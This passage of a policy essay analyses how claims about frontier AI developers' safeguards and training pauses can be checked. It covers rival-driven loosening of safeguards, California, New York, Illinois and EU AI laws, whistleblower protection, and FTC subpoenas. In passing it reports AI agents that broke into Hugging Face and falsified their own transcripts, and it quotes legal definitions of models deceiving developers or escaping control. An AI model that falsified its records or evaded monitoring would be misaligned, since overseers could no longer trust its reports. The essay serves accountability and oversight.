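| A would still be more protective than B | The same attacks on both products after the change | Outside testers, with records from both companies |

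A could easily get the second point wrong because the public cannot see every safeguard. Anthropic hid some of Claude Fable 5's protections in June 2026, and a rival that tested the model then might have missed them. In the 2025 tests, GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with simulated crimes, but OpenAI had relaxed some of its filters for Anthropic, so a competitor could not fairly cite those results as proof that OpenAI's products were unprotected.

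If B has published its model's weights, the first two points become much easier. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model without B's filters or monitoring, and evaluators don't need B's permission to examine it.

The fourth point is probably the hardest. Even if B's model is just as dangerous and has no safeguards at all, A's change may still help people whom B's model did not help. They may live where B does not sell its product, lack the hardware to run it, or simply not know about it. Suppose that 1,000 people want help with a serious attack and that 500 of them can get it from B. A's present safeguards let 5% of attackers through, and the relaxed ones would let 20% through. If A's safeguards work equally well on everyone, the number of attackers who get help from at least one model would rise from

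500 + 0.05 × 500 = 525

to

500 + 0.20 × 500 = 600.

That is an increase of 14%, all of it due to A. A's change would add no attackers only if every attacker could already use B's model. These numbers are invented, but they show why A needs evidence about the attackers as well as the two models. The evaluator would also need to know how much extra harm A would accept. Every developer that Stelling and colleagues examined scored below 25% on defining its tolerance for risk, so it is unclear how much extra harm "does not meaningfully increase" would allow.

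A should tell B about the problem before relaxing anything. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement already covers jailbreaks, and B might fix the problem within days. If B disputed the claim, it could give an evaluator the records A couldn't see. A would lose little by waiting for the result, unless its real reason for the change was commercial.

### How one false claim leads to the next

If developer A relaxes its safeguards because of a false claim that developer B has weakened its own, developer C can then truthfully say that a rival has lowered its protection. C may relax its own safeguards for that reason without having lied or made a mistake.

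OpenAI's condition that it remain more protective than its rival should prevent this, but only if developers measure one another's safeguards accurately. Suppose that A blocks 95% of serious misuse, B blocks 80%, and both follow this rule. With accurate measurements, A could lower its rate to 81%, but B could not use that to justify weakening its own safeguards, because A would still be more protective.

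Now suppose that each company underestimates the other's safeguards by ten percentage points, and goes as low as it thinks the rule allows:

| Step | What the company believes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A thinks B blocks 70% | A goes from 95% to 71% |
| 2 | B thinks A blocks 61% | B goes from 80% to 62% |
| 3 | A thinks B blocks 52% | A goes from 71% to 53% |

After three steps, A blocks little more than half of serious misuse. Both companies believe they have obeyed the rule at every step, and each can point to a real reduction by the other.

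Even unbiased errors in a developer's estimates of its rival's safeguards can lower standards. If it underestimates them, it may use that as an excuse to relax its own, but if it overestimates them, it leaves its own unchanged, so the errors do not cancel out.

A single evaluator could break this sequence by testing both products in the same way before either company makes a change. A's permission to use weaker safeguards could also expire after 60 days unless the evaluator confirmed that B was still less protective. A mistake about B would then be less likely to weaken A's safeguards permanently.

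## What laws require developers to disclose and prove

Evaluators and rivals can check a developer's claim only as far as the developer lets them, but a law can compel the developer to answer. An invented case shows how far current law would help. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year announces that it has stopped all training of its newest model because tests showed that it could help someone make a biological weapon. The tests are real, but the company has secretly continued training the model in a rented data centre.

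The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, are similar and take effect on 1 January 2027. All three cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations but reserve most duties for "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year. The European Union's AI Act covers companies that put general-purpose models on the European market.

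| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Commission's powers: 2 August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | Same as New York | Without undue delay |
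| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

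### Reporting an incident and justifying a pause

None of these laws requires a developer to explain why it paused training. The states require reports of "critical safety incidents", which they define in almost the same words:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
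- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

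The company in the example found a dangerous ability while testing the model. Nobody was hurt and the model didn't deceive anyone, so the company has no incident to report and none of the states' deadlines starts.

It can be hard to tell whether even a real attack counts as a critical safety incident under SB 53. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, when the law already applied, but nobody has reported deaths, injuries or damage near $1 billion. The best argument for counting it is that agents falsified some of their own transcripts during a test of something else. OpenAI would then have had to decide whether the falsification showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Outsiders cannot get its answer through a public-records request, because SB 53 exempts incident reports. From 1 January 2027, California's emergency office must produce an annual summary of the incidents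 it has reviewed, with the companies' names removed.

When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. This duty doesn't apply to models that are never released, so OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra without publishing any test results.

Large developers must also send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. If the company's staff were using the new model, the summary might include the worrying test result. The state would have to keep the summary confidential, but officials could compare it with the public announcement.

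The states do require a large developer that makes a material change to its published safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer therefore has to explain publicly why it relaxed its framework in response to a rival, but not why it stopped training. Large developers must also follow their own frameworks, though in Illinois the framework rules start only in 2028. If the company's framework said it would stop training at this level of danger, continuing in secret would break the law even without the false announcement.

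### The false part of the announcement

All three states forbid developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The announcement probably qualifies, since stopping a training run is a way to manage its danger. It would not qualify if the company had only forgotten to switch off one small job on 20 chips, because that error would hardly be material.

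The ban also covers exaggeration. Suppose the company did stop training, but because it was short of chips, and it invented the worrying test to impress investors. Its claim about the test would be a false statement about catastrophic risk. A developer could still exaggerate smaller dangers without breaking these laws. For instance, if OpenAI had lied in 2019 about how useful GPT-2 was for spam, the potential harm would probably have been too small to count as catastrophic.

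Each state exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. This would protect a developer that honestly misread a difficult biology test, but not managers who said that training had stopped while they were paying for it to continue. Vague statements, such as OpenAI's "cannot rule out" in August 2026, carry even less legal risk.

The penalties are small for a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, which takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. If a false announcement brought in more than $1 million of extra investment, the fine alone would not deter the company, even if the state was certain to find out. Smaller developers must also obey the ban, but the penalty sections name only large ones.

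### Who could obtain the training records

Proving that training continued requires job records from the company or from the data centre that rented it the chips. Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty. The law creates no power to inspect a developer's computers, so the attorney general would have to rely on general investigative powers or obtain the records through a lawsuit. It requires developers to keep unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years, but it does not mention training logs.

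New York's new office has more discretion, since it can write rules that require further reports or publications if they would help safety and transparency. For example, it could require a developer that announces a safety pause to file the start date, the affected runs and the conditions for restarting, though the law does not oblige it to do so.

Illinois will be the only one of the three states to require independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, a developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks compliance with the section containing the framework rules and the ban on false statements, so it would have good reason to compare an announced pause with the job records. The developer must provide everything "reasonably necessary", including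 unredacted documents, but can forbid the auditor to copy or remove them.

The audit has several weaknesses. The company chooses and pays the auditor, although the fee cannot depend on the result and neither may have a financial interest in the other. If regulators read the ban on financial interests broadly, it could exclude a firm like Accenture, which has a joint business group with Anthropic. A lie told just after one audit might go unexamined for almost a year. The company then has 30 days to publish the report with redactions, and the Illinois General Assembly gave the attorney general a right only to the redacted version.

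An auditor under SB 315 also checks whether the company follows the rules, but doesn't have to test its models. This autumn, NPR found no law that required outside testing. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that such a law should also specify how extensive the tests must be, because companies now "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators.

The European Commission has the strongest powers to demand evidence. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to request documents and information from providers of general-purpose models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91*. A request must set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. A panel of independent scientists can ask the Commission to make such a request. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can also evaluate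 a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the model and its source code.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as escalating steps. The Commission would probably first ask the company when training stopped and which runs the pause covered. These rules don't punish the false announcement itself, but if the company repeated the lie in its answer, it could be fined up to $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

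The company's best defence might be that it had not yet put the new model on the European market. The Commission could still ask about the models the company sells there, but its right to the training records of an unreleased model is less clear. That limits its ability to check claims about unreleased models, which are the hardest for outsiders to verify.

### Protection for staff who report a lie

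An employee could expose the secret training run much sooner than an audit would. SB 53 protects staff who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They need "reasonable cause" to believe what they report, so they can be wrong without losing protection.

If an employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can temporarily block the dismissal while it considers the case. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that employees in California can bring these cases themselves and recover their legal fees.

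SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who schedules training jobs is the most likely to notice that the run has continued, but may not be in that group. That engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. SB 53 also does not list journalists or outside evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures, which could matter in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissals in October.

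Illinois has similar rules and also lets staff use the attorney general's workplace hotline. Large developers in both states must provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints and tell the person who made the complaint each month what they have done about it. New York's act does not protect staff, so an employee there would depend on other laws.

### Consumer law, securities law and the FTC inquiry

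A false safety statement can also break laws that aren't specific to AI. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives consumers. A statement is generally deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. A false claim that a chatbot cannot reveal a customer's files would clearly qualify. It is less clear whether the FTC could act over a false claim to have paused an unreleased model, since that may not affect anyone's decision to subscribe. Its case would be stronger if the company used the pause to advertise its current products as safer than a rival's.

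Securities law fits the invented case better. It applies when a false statement would matter to a reasonable investor, and a training pause can delay the next model and the revenue expected from it. Investors who sue under the main anti-fraud rule must show that the company lied knowingly or recklessly, but those who bought shares under a false prospectus usually don't have to. Anthropic disclosed its planned delay in a prospectus in October, so a lie about it could have cost the company far more than $1 million. The anti-fraud rule also covers private share sales, so staying private doesn't exempt a developer.

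The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The inquiry became public on 30 September. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* reported that it started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have been the original reason for it. A senior official confirmed in ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that the FTC is looking into allegations of unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers.

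In mid-October the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* cites a source who said the subpoenas seek documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with some marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to take testimony from senior executives. The documents could let the FTC compare what the companies told the public with what their staff knew, which outsiders usually cannot do. The day before the subpoenas became public, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws.

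NDTV Profit also reported that the FTC expected to examine METR. An evaluator may hold evidence that a developer removed from its public report, and the government could obtain that evidence with a subpoena. But developers might then show evaluators less, because anything they share could end up in a federal investigation.

The inquiry does not show that either company deceived anyone. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported that when the inquiry became public, the FTC had not said whether it had found a violation or what it might do. The inquiry's scope is also narrower than public safety, so it might establish that a company misled its customers without deciding whether a training run was dangerous.

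### The White House accord and proposals for new laws

On 29 September, the day before the FTC confirmed its inquiry, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. According to NPR, they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. House Speaker Mike Johnson called the commitments voluntary. When asked whether the accord was binding, President Trump said it was "morally" binding.

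The accord would therefore do little in the invented case. The company could break its pledges without paying a fine, and officials would gain no right to see its records. The pledges might still have an indirect legal effect. If a company advertised that an independent auditor had checked its safety practices when none had, the FTC could treat the advertisement as deceptive.

In November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to stop AI from completely taking over its own improvement, and would control the overall pace of frontier development. He said that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the principles voluntarily. A legal requirement for embedded evaluators would help verification most, because a company could no longer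 end its evaluators' access when it disliked their findings. Speed limits would be much harder to enforce. METR's estimate of how much Anthropic had accelerated ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, so if the legal limit were 2, the company could plausibly claim to be above or below it.

Someone would also have to check the auditors. The nonprofit Fathom has pushed for laws to establish "independent verification organizations" that would examine AI companies' work. The original 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. That protection would encourage developers to seek an outside check, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, another 2025 California bill, would have required AI auditors to enroll with the state and let people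 report auditors' misconduct.

### Penalties and early warnings

A penalty for false alarms makes exaggeration more expensive, but it can also make honest developers keep quiet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that early tests leave a 30% chance that a model is dangerous. If it is, a prompt warning would prevent $250 million of harm. If it isn't, the warning would waste $10 million on precautions. On average, the warning is worth

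0.3 × $250 million − 0.7 × $10 million = $68 million

to the public. If the law fined a developer $1 million for every warning that proved wrong, each such warning would cost it $700,000 on average, while silence would cost it nothing. It might well wait for better evidence, and the warning could come too late.

A California Assembly analysis lists amendments that added the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The exemption makes sense because developers should be able to warn of a danger early without being penalized if they turn out to be wrong. The lower penalty is harder to defend, because the exemption means that large fines would fall mainly on developers that lied or ignored their own evidence, and $1 million is too little to deter a company with billions in revenue.

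According to the same analysis, legislators narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause harm. For these kinds, developers don't have to report false alarms, but they also don't have to report near misses, which can reveal a weakness before anybody is hurt. A mistaken report of a near miss would do little damage if it were confidential.

Under existing law, a court can also treat the company's claim that the model was dangerous more leniently than its claim that training stopped. Assessing danger takes judgement, so the company deserves some allowance for honest error. But it can look up in its own records whether training stopped, which makes a false claim about that much harder to excuse.

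Developers can still avoid the ban by saying less. The company could have announced a delay and given no reason, which would have left outsiders with even less to check. Legislators could require any large developer that publicly announces a safety pause to tell a regulator confidentially, within a few days, what it stopped, when and why. California already lets developers amend an incident report when they learn more. If the same rule applied to pauses, a developer could warn early and correct an honest mistake later.
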